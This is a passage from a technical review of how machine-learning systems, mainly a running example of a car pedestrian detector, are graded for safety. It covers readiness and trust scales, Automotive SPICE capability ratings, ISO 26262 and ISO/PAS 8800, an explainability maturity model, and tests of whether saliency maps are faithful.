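These accounts make it plausible that the levels prompt teams to ask difficult questions early. The problem with the fireflies is similar to one a pedestrian detector would have in a new city. But the accounts are weak evidence that the levels lead to better products. Lavin and colleagues are judging their own method, they do not compare it with a team that worked differently, and several of the benefits they list are guesses about what would otherwise have gone wrong. The machine-learning work on meteors began in 2017, three years before the first paper on the levels, so part of that story may be hindsight. None of the five cases involves a machine that could hit and injure someone. Lavin and colleagues do not overstate what the framework can do in this respect, and compare it to "a pilot's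 checklist, not autopilot".

### Trust as a second scale

A car's detector can pass every technical review and still fail because of how drivers respond to it. They may switch it off if it brakes for shadows, or stop watching the road if it works perfectly for a year. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem for spacecraft that make some of their own decisions. The paper, written by members of a group that the US Space Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office formed in 2019, grades readiness and trust on separate nine-level scales.

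Each readiness level has criteria for four aspects: how far tests have shown correct behaviour, how well the system suits its role and environment, how finished the software is, and how well operators can work with it. The trust levels depend on who finds the system's performance acceptable and, from level 2, understandable. This is the designer at levels 1 and 2, a tester at levels 3 and 4, and an operator from level 5, first in simulation and later in real operations. Level 9 requires acceptance by the whole community of operators, including under conditions known to cause errors.

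Hobbs and colleagues illustrate both scales with an imaginary satellite, controlled by a neural network, that docks with another satellite. At readiness level 7, the real satellite practises with a simulated partner, so nothing can collide. At level 8, both satellites are real, and operators approve each phase before it begins. Level 9 requires successful missions in more than one programme, which is stricter than level 9 in Lavin's framework.

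Users are overconfident when they highly trust a system with low readiness, and underconfident in the reverse case. Combining trust and readiness into a single number would hide this difference. For example, a detector at readiness 5 is dangerous if drivers already rely on it, while one at readiness 8 is only wasted if drivers keep it switched off.

The trust scale has its own weakness because it measures acceptance, and people can accept a system that does not deserve it. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish trust from trustworthiness, the system's real competence, and cite research showing that people tend to initially assume automation is perfect. Quick acceptance by drivers might therefore be a warning sign. The definitions also need editing. The software criterion for readiness level 7 requires only early prototypes, in the same words as level 3, although level 6 already requires flight-standard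 code. Hobbs and colleagues call their scales a starting point and ask readers to report any use of them, "whether successful or problematic".

### New roads, retraining and failure rates

In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) set out the main objections to readiness levels, focusing on military systems. They criticize the traditional scale, but much of their criticism also applies to Lavin's.

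A system can reach level 7 and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. Lavin and colleagues partly address this by requiring developers to test the model on data from different sources at level 6 and to state its intended use on the system's card. But people tend to quote the level without the card. A developer could prevent this by including the operational design domain in the grade, as in "level 8 for dry urban roads in daylight at up to 50 km/h". Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026) make this a rule in *RAIL*. If a maker claims that a detector works in all weathers but has tested it only on dry roads, the assessor grades the all-weather claim, and the level will usually be lower than for dry roads alone.

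Browne and Bailey also warn that a system that was ready at deployment can become "un-ready", for instance after retraining. Lavin's framework is strongest here, because a retrained detector automatically drops to level 7 or below. There the team tests it on a "golden dataset", a fixed set of cases used for every version. If retraining has made the detector worse at recognising children, these tests should reveal it, provided the dataset includes enough children. However, the robustness checks belong to level 6, so a detector that drops only to level 7 could return to the road without repeating them. For a braking system, level 6 would be a more sensible minimum.

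A model's performance can also decline without any change to the model. *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders* (Souei, Ur Rehman and colleagues, 2026) reviews AI for a treatment that uses implanted electrodes to relieve conditions such as Parkinson's disease. In one study it cites, the accuracy of programs that classify sleep from brain signals fell from 92 to 76 per cent across nights. Lavin and colleagues rely on monitoring and regular reviews to catch such a decline, so a system's readiness level may be out of date by the time somebody reads it.

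The objection about failure rates is harder to answer. Two detectors can both be at level 8 even if one misses one pedestrian in a thousand and the other misses one in a hundred thousand, because each only has to meet the requirements its own maker wrote. The card can include the failure rate. In Lavin and Renard's example card, a level 7 program that adjusts solar panels was stable in 98.8 per cent of simulated scenarios. That rate may be fine for solar panels, but it would be alarming in a braking system at the same level.

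Lavin and colleagues also require a risk figure for every requirement, which is the probability of failure multiplied by the component's importance on a scale of 1 to 10. This helps a team decide what to test first, but it is a poor measure of safety. A missed pedestrian with an importance of 10 and a probability of one in a thousand scores 0.01, the same as a wrong dashboard icon with an importance of 1 and a probability of one in a hundred. Browne and Bailey's approach is more direct. They ask for measured rates of misses and false alarms across many conditions, and for someone responsible to decide whether those rates are tolerable for the task.

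### Trials and adaptations since 2025

Most of the recent work changes the scale instead of testing it. Browne and Bailey add five gates for military AI: the system's behaviour must match its commanders' intentions, test results must justify confidence in it, and the programme must have proper oversight, suitable data and trained operators. They leave many of the thresholds unspecified. Vasquez and colleagues report case studies in which commercially mature systems at level 9 on the traditional scale scored as low as 1 on a related framework.

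Vasquez and colleagues merge Lavin's levels with two other scales. An assessor first sets a level from 1 to 9 based on the source of the evidence, such as a benchmark, a pilot or sustained operation. Known weaknesses in six areas, including data quality and the legality of using the data, can then cap the level at 6 or 4. A regulated product cannot exceed 7 unless its documents state that an authority has certified it, and a product in use cannot reach 9 unless its documents describe how it is monitored. The final level is the lowest of these numbers. If the detector is in a street pilot (level 7) but its documents show that the pictures include hardly any wheelchair users, a data cap of 4 would lower the whole system to level 4.

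In the six areas, however, the grade drops only for an admitted weakness, never for missing information. That is reasonable for sorting research papers, but in a safety assessment a maker could get a better grade by leaving problems out of the documents.

Researchers tried several scales on ten graduate theses, with a language model as the assessor. The average grade was 4.7 on the traditional scale, 6.2 on a European adaptation for AI, and 4.5 on the researchers' own scale, which used a panel of separate model-based assessors. Two theses got a 4 on the traditional scale and a 7 on the European one. The choice of scale can therefore move a grade by three levels even when the work and the underlying language model stay the same. The trial cannot show which scale is right, because no experts had graded the theses.

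The largest application is by Souei and colleagues, who graded 239 published studies, although they used their own adapted readiness scale, which is not clearly Lavin's. Two reviewers graded each study independently, and a senior colleague settled any disagreements they could not resolve through discussion. They placed 86.2 per cent of the studies at levels 2 to 4, the rest at levels 5 and 6, and none at level 7 or above. Most of the studies reported encouraging results on their own data, but only 14 had tested a model on patients from another institution. The levels were useful here because they revealed a gap that was not visible in the accuracy figures. Souei and colleagues caution that they may have missed later clinical trials, and they want a scale designed for clinical AI from the start.

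*Machine Learning for Human-Autonomy Teaming in Surgical Skill Assessment*, a 2026 review, adapts NASA's scale to programs that judge surgeons' skills. In addition to the level, it gives separate scores for external validation, interpretability and four other properties. None of these studies compares projects that followed readiness levels with projects that did not, so the levels' effect on safety remains unmeasured.

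*Beyond Model Readiness* (2026) criticizes readiness levels for grading the technology but not the institution that will use it. For example, a city could buy a level 8 detector for its buses but have nobody on staff to read the monitoring reports.

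## Automotive SPICE: grading how carmakers develop machine learning

Automotive SPICE grades how reliably a development team carries out each of its processes, from writing requirements to releasing the product. It has been the car industry's common model for such assessments since 2005. A carmaker can send assessors to a supplier, whereas a city that buys braking systems for its buses has little chance of finding out how the detector's maker works. The German Association of the Automotive Industry (VDA) maintains the model through its quality management centre, VDA QMC.

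Version 4.0, published as VDA QMC's *Automotive SPICE PAM v40* (2023), was the first to include processes for machine learning. Version 4.1 followed in 2026, and assessors now apply it using VDA's *Automotive SPICE Guideline Edition_2026* (2026). The update changes little for learned components. VDA QMC's preview, *Automotive SPICE® Process Assessment / Reference Model* (2026), lists the same machine-learning processes as before. In *Automotive SPICE 4.1*, Harman (2026), a member of the working group behind the model, expected the update to remove only one machine-learning practice, which was about limiting computing resources. The guidelines also gain a chapter on AI tools that help engineers do their work, which are separate from AI inside the car.

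### Five processes for a learned component

A supplier uses the ordinary software processes to decide what its software must do and which parts to train. According to the testing company UL, special processes replace programmers' detailed design for the trained parts. Version 4.0 has four such processes, plus a supporting process for data. The examples in the right-hand column below are invented.

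| Process | What assessors look for | A weakness they might find |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements analysis | Testable requirements for the model and its data, including which characteristics the data must cover and in what proportions | Nobody has stated how many pictures should show wheelchair users |
| Architecture | A documented design of the model and the software around it, with starting values and ranges for the training settings | The design omits the program that crops each picture before the model receives it |
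| Training | A plan that defines when training may start and stop, and data selected according to that plan | The engineers stop when the deadline arrives |
| Model testing | Test scenarios with their frequencies and expected results, separate test data, and tests of both the trained model and the version that goes into the car | The engineers test the large model in the data centre but not the compressed one in the car |
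| Data management | A system for collecting, labelling and checking data, with quality criteria and measures against bias | Two labelling teams disagree about whether someone pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian |

Assessors examine documents and data, and interview the people who do and manage the work. They also check traceability, the ability to follow a requirement to its data and tests and back again. VDA QMC warns that links alone do not prove that the linked items agree. For example, a requirement for pictures taken at dusk could link to a folder of pictures taken at noon.

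Under the March 2026 draft of the rating rules, VDA's *Automotive SPICE® Guidelines* (2026), assessors may rate a supplier's test plan as "partially achieved" at best if engineers use the test pictures to make major changes to the model. Each round of changes leaks some information about the test pictures into the model. After a failed test, the team must check whether the same pictures can still provide reliable evidence, and may need new ones. The draft does not penalise repeated attempts as such. Revising a design is a normal part of the process, because even experienced engineers cannot be sure it will work the first time it is trained.

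"Validation" has two meanings here. In the training process, it means tuning the settings that control training. Product validation is a separate process that applies to end products people use directly. In VDA's example of an automatic gearbox, engineers verify how long a gear change takes by measuring it, but they need feedback from users or their representatives to validate how it feels. A pedestrian detector has no direct users, so whoever makes the complete braking system or the car is responsible for validation. A supplier could therefore do well in all five machine-learning processes before anyone has checked whether the car brakes for pedestrians.

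Automotive SPICE gives little weight to robustness and explainability. VDA QMC mentions robustness as a possible requirement, explainability as a possible criterion for judging the architecture, and extra data sets for safety, fairness or robustness as an option. These all appear in explanatory notes, which are not obligatory. Unless the customer asks for it, a supplier can get full marks without testing whether a printed pattern on a coat fools its detector. Lami and Falcini (2026), in *Critical Analysis of ASPICE® 4.0 Machine Learning Engineering Process Requirements*, call the new processes a "first baseline" and intend their analysis to help the working groups improve them.

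### How ratings become a capability level

An Automotive SPICE assessment gives each process its own capability level, so the result is a profile in which data management might be at level 3 and model testing at level 1. Assessors work out each level by rating the process on nine features, called process attributes. The 1993 software model instead gave a whole organisation one of five levels.

| Level | Name | What it means | Attributes rated |
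|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Incomplete | The process does not achieve its purpose | None |
| 1 | Performed | The process achieves its purpose | Process performance |
| 2 | Managed | The team plans and monitors the work and controls what it produces | Performance management; work product management |
| 3 | Established | The team follows a defined process | Process definition; process deployment |
| 4 | Predictable | The team uses measurements to keep the process within set limits | Quantitative analysis; quantitative control |
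| 5 | Innovating | The organisation keeps improving the process as its needs change | Process innovation; innovation implementation |

Assessors rate each attribute as "not achieved" (0 to 15 per cent), "partially achieved" (above 15 to 50), "largely achieved" (above 50 to 85) or "fully achieved" (above 85). They can also split each of the two middle bands in half. A process reaches a level if all its attributes at that level are at least largely achieved and all those at lower levels are fully achieved.

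Suppose the start-up has grown into an established supplier, and a carmaker's assessors examine its process for model testing. They begin with process performance, which here depends on seven practices. They rate six of them at 90 per cent each. The seventh is the test plan, which they rate at 40 per cent. It can be "partially achieved" at best, because the engineers have repeatedly adjusted the detector to do better on the test pictures. A simple average of the seven ratings is (6 × 90 + 40) / 7 = 82.9 per cent, which is "largely achieved".

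| Attribute | Finding | Achievement | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process performance | Good practice, except that test pictures influenced the model | 83% | Largely |
| Performance management | The team plans, staffs and monitors its testing | 92% | Fully |
| Work product management | Reviewers check every test report, and the team keeps all versions | 90% | Fully |
| Process definition | The company has a standard process for model testing | 88% | Fully |
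| Process deployment | The team follows the standard, but two new testers lack training | 75% | Largely |

The last four ratings are good enough for level 3. But level 2 already requires process performance to be fully achieved, so the supplier's model testing is at level 1. If the supplier collects new test pictures and keeps its engineers away from them, process performance could rise above 85 per cent, and the process would go straight to level 3.

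The rule sensibly prevents good planning from compensating for a poor test. A simple average is a weaker safeguard. If the other six practices were rated at 95 per cent and the test plan at 50, the average would be 88.6 per cent, and the supplier would reach level 3 even though its test pictures had influenced the model. VDA QMC allows several rating methods and leaves the choice to the lead assessor, who must record it in the report. A buyer should therefore check the test plan's own rating.

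The percentages are also less exact than they look, because each is a judgement of how far a team has achieved something like a test plan, not a count of something like missed pedestrians. In this example, the gap between 85 and 86 per cent makes a difference of two levels.

### Carmakers assess suppliers, and suppliers assess themselves

Each assessment has a sponsor, who requests it and provides the money or staff. The sponsor can be a supplier seeking a first-party assessment or a carmaker seeking a second-party one. The results can also form part of the evidence for approving a product and its production process. In long supply chains, the braking system's maker is both a supplier to the carmaker and a customer of the detector's maker. The model therefore includes a process for monitoring suppliers, in which the customer regularly reviews each supplier's work, progress and problems.

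An international scheme called intacs certifies the assessors. Their report covers the processes of particular projects and does not certify a detector. Carmakers and suppliers, the two sides of these assessments, write the model together. According to Harman, who works for the supplier Valeo, the core members of the working group include BMW, Mercedes-Benz and VW as well as Bosch, Nvidia and other suppliers. Their joint involvement makes the model more likely to suit real projects and harder for either side to use against the other. But the group's list of members includes no regulators or road safety organisations.

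The sponsor chooses which processes to assess, and that choice affects how much a good result means. VDA recommends a base of project management and four supporting processes, such as quality assurance, plus at least one of four sets of engineering processes, which cover systems, software, hardware and machine learning. A carmaker that adds only the software set would learn little about how the supplier trained its detector. Validation and risk management are optional.

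The scope can also change during the assessment if the sponsor agrees and the assessors document the change. In an example in the draft guidelines, an assessment starts with ten processes and ends with eight, all reported at level 1. A carmaker that looked only at the grades would not notice that system verification was one of the two processes dropped. A supplier cannot get a process removed just because it has nothing to show. Assessors should normally rate that process as not achieved, which is stricter than the readiness scale by Vasquez and colleagues, where missing information does not lower the grade.

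Assessors can rate the same process separately for different sites or methods. If the supplier labels daytime pictures in one city and night-time pictures in another, separate ratings may show that only the first site checks its labels, which a combined rating could hide.

Most car industry assessments do not go above level 3, and VDA provides no rating rules for levels 4 and 5 because assessors have too little experience with them. Level 4 requires a team to measure how its process performs and find out why the results vary. This would be useful for a detector whose quality can change with every retraining, but few carmakers ask for it.

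### What ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 add

A carmaker with excellent profiles from all its suppliers still has to show that its car is safe. According to UL's *Automotive SPICE® Pocket Guide*, companies that implement the model can also fulfil a large part of ISO 26262, the standard on malfunctions. A table in the guide matches processes with parts of the standard. For instance, software requirements analysis supports the specification of software safety requirements. The table lists no matching part for the machine-learning processes and data management, only a dash.

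ISO 26262 also sets requirements for the product itself. For its most demanding class, D, the target is less than one random hardware fault that could defeat a safety function per hundred million hours of operation. An engineer has to support that figure by analyzing the actual camera, computer and brakes, and a capability level can't replace that analysis. The target doesn't cover a detector that misses a wheelchair user while all its hardware is working.

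ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI safety in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue with less consensus than a full standard needs. It builds on ISO 26262 and on ISO 21448, which covers harm that occurs without a malfunction. Developers must derive the AI component's safety requirements from what the whole vehicle must do. They then analyse how errors in the data or the model could violate those requirements, and argue, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. They must also plan how to keep the system safe in use.

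Suppose two suppliers are both rated level 3 in every machine-learning process. One is required to detect 99.5 per cent of pedestrians and the other 95 per cent, and each achieves its required rate. If people step in front of the carmaker's fleet 10,000 times a year, the first detector will fail to detect a person in time 50 times and the second 500 times. Automotive SPICE assessors check that the requirement exists, is testable and matches what the customer wants, while ISO/PAS 8800 requires someone to justify the detection rate itself.

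*A Case Study on defining traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi Roudposhti, Hawkins and Burton, 2025) argues that specifying these requirements systematically is one of the most significant challenges in assuring the safety of machine learning. A good process can help, because a supplier that already links its requirements, data and tests has much of the material for the safety argument, but that argument may still fail.

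### Does a mature process lead to a better product?

These gaps would matter less if good processes reliably led to good products. Most of the evidence on this comes from conventional software and older maturity models, and much of it is favourable. *How Software Process Improvement Helped Motorola* (Diaz and Sligo, 1997) compared 34 projects in one division of the company. Projects at level 2 of the Capability Maturity Model had 890 defects per million lines of code, with line counts converted to a common programming language, compared with 411 at level 3, 205 at level 4 and 126 at level 5. But Motorola was reporting on its own programme, and the higher-level projects may also have had more experienced staff or easier tasks.

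*Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort in Software Product Development* (Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter, 2000) used statistical models of 30 products from one large IT firm to separate some of these influences. A one per cent rise in maturity was associated with about 1.6 per cent higher quality, measured by how few defects the code contained. Higher maturity required more effort, but the firm saved more effort than this because it had fewer defects to repair. Maturity is measured on an ordinal scale, which makes percentage changes hard to interpret, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the exact figure.

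A mature process might remove many small errors and leave the dangerous ones. Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter (2012) examined this in *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?*, using 7,545 defects from projects at a major software firm. Severe defects were less likely where processes were more mature. The benefit was greater for large or complex systems and smaller when the requirements were ambiguous or incomplete, which is a reason for caution about learned components, because their written requirements are never complete.

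Even the highest maturity level leaves a lot of uncertainty about a particular product. In *Software Effort, Quality, and Cycle Time*, Agrawal and Chari (2007) studied 37 projects from four organisations, all at level 5. Their statistical models were off by about 12 per cent on average when predicting effort and duration, but by about 49 per cent when predicting the number of defects.

The study closest to Automotive SPICE is *Validating the ISO/IEC 15504 Measure of Software Requirements Analysis Process Capability* (El Emam and Birk, 2000). Automotive SPICE grew out of ISO/IEC 15504, which also rated each process separately. El Emam and Birk used assessments of 56 projects worldwide and asked about each project's performance, including its productivity and whether it kept to budget. Better requirements analysis was strongly related to productivity, but only in organisations with more than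 50 IT staff. The evidence for smaller organisations was weak, so a carmaker should be careful about what it concludes from the profile of a six-person start-up. The study did not measure whether the products were safe.

None of these studies assigned companies to maturity levels at random, and companies whose improvement programmes failed had less reason to publish their figures. Still, several studies using different methods reached similar conclusions, so mature processes probably tend to reduce defects in conventional software, at least in larger organisations.

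There is much less evidence for machine learning. *Maturity Framework for Enhancing Machine Learning Quality* (Castelli, Chouliaras and Goldenberg, 2025) presents a method for assessing the quality of machine-learning systems and an accompanying maturity framework. It reports that, during large-scale use at the travel company Booking.com, quality improved over time and the business benefited. This shows that a large company can apply such a framework to many working systems. But the company was evaluating its own method, quality scores can rise because teams learn how to score well, and hotel recommendations are not safety-critical.

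The machine-learning processes in Automotive SPICE plausibly prevent some common mistakes, such as mixing test pictures with training pictures or testing the wrong version of a model. It is unknown whether suppliers with higher capability levels produce detectors that miss fewer people. Carmakers could find out by running the detectors of several dozen assessed suppliers on the same secret set of road recordings and comparing the results with the suppliers' capability profiles, many of which they already have.

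### When conforming is not enough

A company can also meet every formal requirement for managing AI and still have weak practices. *CEDAR-42001*, published in June 2026 by researchers at Ben-Gurion University, examines this possibility for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. The researchers broke the standard's requirements into 159 questions for assessors. For each question, 26 rules turn the auditor's findings into a verdict, such as conformity or a major nonconformity. The second stage leaves that verdict unchanged and adds the maturity grade described earlier, the part of the system concerned, a target level that depends on how much harm a failure could do, and a recommended action.

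The researchers tried the method on an invented company that operates a fleet of autonomous vehicles. Counting one item per question, 143 of the 159 audit items (89.9 per cent) conformed to the standard, but only 49 of those 143 (34.3 per cent) reached high assurance. An auditor who reported only conformity would have made the company look nearly faultless. With the extra grades, its managers would also have seen which 94 conforming items might need more work.

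The percentages do not describe the industry, because the company is invented. The researchers wrote both the company's records and the rules for grading them, and different records would have produced a different gap. Even with the same records, the share that reached high assurance ranged from 22.4 to 46.2 per cent under other reasonable definitions. A constructed case can show that the method works from start to finish, that the two grades can diverge widely, and how much the result depends on definitions. It cannot show how often real companies conform on paper while their practices are weak, or whether items with high assurance lead to fewer accidents.

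Constructed records also avoid one of the main difficulties of a real assessment, which is that people have to assign the scores and may disagree. The software always produces the same result from the same scores, but *CEDAR-42001* does not claim that independent assessors would assign the same ones. To test that, two teams would have to grade the same real company without seeing each other's results.

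The researchers also applied the method to a real accident in October 2023, when another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi stopped, but then began a programmed pull-over manoeuvre while the pedestrian was still underneath it, and remote staff could not intervene in time. Using the method, the researchers linked the documented problems to perception, decision-making, human oversight and management, and suggested actions for each. This is useful for organising investigators' findings. But the researchers already knew what had gone wrong, so the exercise does not show that an audit before the accident would have identified the manoeuvre as a danger.

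## A maturity model for explainability, and what explanations can prove

A supplier can do well under Automotive SPICE without explaining any of its detector's decisions. In *A Maturity Model for Practical Explainability in Artificial Intelligence-Based Applications*, Muñoz-Ordóñez, Cobos and colleagues (2025) proposed a model specifically for explainability, called MM4XAI-AE (XAI stands for explainable AI). It grades one application at a time, in any field. They adapted its levels from CMMI and organised it around three dimensions: technical foundations, structured design and human-centred explainability. Roughly, these cover the choice of model and tools, how carefully developers built and tested the application, and whether non-specialists can use the explanations.

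### Four levels and 23 indicators

An assessor decides whether the application meets each of 23 indicators, yes or no, and adds up the points.

| Level | Name | What the application must add | Indicators | Points each | Score for this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operational | A suitable type of model, a ready-made platform, validated code from elsewhere, at least three performance metrics | 4 | 2.5 | 0 to under 10 |
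| 2 | Justified | Reasons for the task and its relevance; methodical handling of data, training, tuning and results; release to users | 12 | 1.67 | 10 to under 30 |
| 3 | Formalized | A stated purpose for interpreting the model, a choice between explaining single decisions and the whole model, a method that suits the type of data | 3 | 10 | 30 to under 60 |
| 4 | Managed | A search for biases in the data, an assessment of ethical responsibility, a comprehensive set of explanation tools, explanations that non-experts can follow | 4 | 10 | 60 to 100 |

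If *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are the numbers of indicators met at levels 1 to 4, the score is 2.5*a* + 1.67*b* + 10*c* + 10*d*. The three dimensions have no scores of their own.

Each level is defined to include everything below it, but the assessor assigns the level from the total score. Each level's score band starts at the maximum score available from the levels below, so an application can reach a level without meeting any of that level's indicators. An application that meets only the four level 1 indicators scores 10, which puts it at level 2. One that meets all sixteen indicators of the first two levels scores 30 and counts as "formalized", although none of the sixteen requires an explanation method. Meeting three more indicators raises the score to 60, which counts as "managed" even if no one has checked the data for bias.

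Points at a high level can also make up for gaps at a low one. Automotive SPICE prevents this by requiring full marks on the lower levels. Suppose the start-up's pedestrian detector meets three indicators at level 1 and nine at level 2, which gives it a score of 22.5 and places it at level 2. The engineers then add heat maps that highlight parts of the camera image, and record that the maps explain single decisions of an opaque model. That earns 30 points and level 3. If they also show the maps to drivers on a simple screen and the assessor accepts this as an explanation for non-experts, the score rises to 62.5 and the detector reaches the top level, even though nobody has had to check whether the heat maps are right.

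### Thirteen applications, graded from their papers

Muñoz-Ordóñez and colleagues tried the model on thirteen published applications. Four AI experts graded them from what the papers reported, because they could not question the developers. Two applications were at level 1, five at level 2, two at level 3 and four at level 4. A program that finds false alarms in network security and one that predicts Alzheimer's disease tied for the highest score, 80.04. The lowest, 9.17, was shared by a tuberculosis detector for chest X-rays and a classifier of herbal plants.

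The tuberculosis detector performed well, with an AUC of 0.951 on one set of X-rays and 0.975 on another. AUC measures how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones, and 1 is perfect. The detector still got a low grade because its developers had used a ready-made platform and reported little else, so the grade does not simply measure accuracy.

Small changes in scoring can change a program's grade, however. The score sheet gives the tuberculosis detector no points for validated code, but the accompanying discussion credits it with validated code. The missing 2.5 points would raise its score to 11.67 and move it to level 2. The discussion also credits the network security program with two indicators that are marked as unmet on the score sheet, and counting them would raise its score to 100. A program that predicts where amphibians live met fifteen of the first sixteen indicators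 and scored 28.37. It would have reached the "formalized" level without any explanation method if its developers had released it to users.

Muñoz-Ordóñez and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have done things they did not report, and that several assessors should corroborate each score in future. They wanted to see whether all four levels would appear, and they take the spread as a sign that the model can measure maturity. But assigning levels at random would also produce a spread. Testing whether people understand a level 4 application better than a level 2 one would provide better evidence.

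### Two kinds of explanation

Whether a high grade means that the explanations are true depends first on what counts as an explanation. ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) distinguishes a rationale from a justification. A rationale identifies causes that affected the system's decision. A justification is information that would be sufficient for choosing that decision, whether or not it played any part. Suppose the car brakes for a woman on a zebra crossing because the detector has learned to react to the white stripes. "There is a person in the road" is a justification, and "there are white stripes" is the rationale. Either one becomes an explanation under the specification once somebody expresses it in a way people can understand.

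TS 6254 is guidance and has no maturity levels. ISO/IEC advises organisations to settle who needs an explanation and what that person will do with it, since a developer looking for a bug and a patient facing a diagnosis need different things. The organisation then chooses a method that suits those needs, the audience's expertise, and how complete and deep the explanation has to be. Aviation regulators also tie explanations to their audience. TS 6254 covers a system from inception to retirement. For verification and validation, it separates evaluating the explanations from using them to evaluate the system.

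ISO/IEC also accepts that an explanation for an end user may put comprehension and control ahead of faithfulness to the system's inner workings. That is sensible for someone who wants to know how to get a loan next time. A safety assessor needs faithfulness first, because an explanation that is easy to understand but gives the wrong cause could hide the fault the assessor is looking for.

The specification defines "behavioural accuracy" as how well the outcomes predicted from an explanation match the system's actual decisions. A false explanation could still score well on this measure. In a city where pedestrians mostly cross at zebra crossings, for example, "it brakes for people" and "it brakes for stripes" lead to almost the same predictions.

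Researchers call an explanation faithful if it identifies what influenced the output and nothing else. MM4XAI-AE has no indicator for faithfulness, so even a score of 100 is no evidence that an application's explanations are faithful.

### How a saliency map works

These heat maps are called saliency maps. The simplest kind uses the gradient to calculate, for each pixel, how much the detector's "pedestrian" score would change if that pixel changed slightly. Pixels with a large effect show up bright.

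Grad-CAM, one of the best-known methods, works on the network's feature maps, which are coarse grids recording how strongly the network detects a certain pattern in each part of the picture. Grad-CAM gives each grid a weight, equal to the average gradient of the "pedestrian" score over that grid. It multiplies each grid by its weight, adds the results and discards anything negative. Suppose a pattern resembling legs has a weight of 0.8 and a pattern resembling shadows has a weight of 0.1. A patch where the legs pattern has strength 0.5 and the shadow pattern 0.9 gets 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.49. A patch with only the shadow gets 0.09, so the legs are highlighted much more strongly than the shadow. Averaging the gradients loses some detail about location, which a variant called HiResCAM avoids by multiplying each value in a grid by its own gradient.

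Many newer image models are vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and compute attention weights that control how much information passes between them. Some explanation methods simply display those weights. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) points out that raw attention shows only part of how information flows, and that a patch with a high weight need not be important to the result.

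### Scrambling the model

One test of a saliency method needs no expert or labelled pictures. The tester replaces the model's trained parameters with random numbers, produces the saliency map again for the same picture and compares the two maps. This replacement removes what a pedestrian detector learned in training, so if the map hardly changes, the original map cannot have shown what the detector had learned.

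Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced this test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), along with a second one in which the model trains on shuffled labels. They found that some existing methods produced maps that depended neither on the model nor on the relation between pictures and labels. They compared such methods to edge detectors, which trace outlines in any picture without training. The maps were convincing because a neatly outlined pedestrian looks like proof that the model detected one.

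*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the tested methods passed fully. Many methods gave sensible-looking maps for a handwritten zero even though the model had trained on random labels and could only guess. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) names guided backpropagation and deconvolution as the most-discussed failures. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes what happens when the software multiplies the gradient by the picture itself. The outline of a bird stays visible however much of the network the tester scrambles, because the outline comes from the picture.

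Newer methods still vary widely in how much their maps change when the model is scrambled. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that scrambling the last three layers of an image classifier barely changed the order of bright and dark areas in maps from one recent method, SplitLRP. The rank correlation between the old and new maps was about 1.00. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) introduces a method that did much better on 100 photographs after complete scrambling. The correlation between its old and new maps was 0.278, and the regions they selected overlapped by only about 4 per cent.

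The result can also depend on how the tester measures similarity. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, allows any suitable measure. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which covers retinal scans, one type of map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original after scrambling, which looks like a clear failure. But the brightest tenth of the two maps overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would produce. Smooth maps can have a high cosine similarity because most of their values are alike. Two maps with the values (1.0, 1.1, 1.0) and (1.1, 1.0, 1.0) have a cosine similarity of 0.997 even though they disagree about the most important patch. A maker who could choose the measure after seeing the results could therefore often decide whether the explanation passes.

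Passing this test is a minimum requirement. It shows that a map depends on the model, but a map that changes completely after scrambling may still have pointed to the wrong place beforehand.

### Covering up what the map highlights

A more direct test is to hide the parts of the picture that the map marks as important. If the map is faithful, the model's confidence should drop quickly. Poolpol and colleagues tested seven saliency methods this way on a model that classifies breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or no lesion. They trained the model on 792 scans and tested it on 116. For each scan, they removed patches in order of importance, 5 per cent at a time, and calculated the area under the confidence curve. A smaller area means a faster drop and a more faithful map. As a baseline, they removed patches in random order.

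The table gives some of their results for two ways of removing a patch. The testers either painted it black or used attention masking, which makes the model ignore the patch.

| Order of removal | Painted black | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |

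With black patches, every method looks about as good as chance, and HiResCAM looks slightly worse. This is probably because the model has never seen a scan with black squares, so its confidence collapses wherever they are. With attention masking, the best two methods, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, do far better than random removal. Grad-CAM does better of the two when the testers restore patches to an empty image, and Gradient Attention Rollout does better when they count only the first 30 per cent of removals. These differences are within the margin of error, so the finding that the methods do no better than chance with black patches is more reliable.

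The maps' appearance was a poor guide to their scores. In a malignant example, all the methods in the table highlighted the lesion, yet their scores differed considerably. The model was right only 57 per cent of the time. Poolpol and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter for faithfulness, since a map should show the basis for a poor model's predictions as accurately as a good one's, but they leave open whether the ranking would hold for stronger models or other tasks.

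### Comparing maps with experts' markings

Doctors usually want to know whether a map points at the disease. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist with five years' experience judged 150 Grad-CAM maps, 50 from each of three sets of scans, without knowing which method had produced them. Only 37 of the maps, about a quarter, highlighted a slice of the scan that contained the lesion, and none pointed accurately to its core. The paper reports better maps for a different type of model, but that comparison needs confirmation because the paper promotes that model and only one radiologist rated the maps. Still, one rater's strictness is unlikely to explain why all 150 Grad-CAM maps missed the core.

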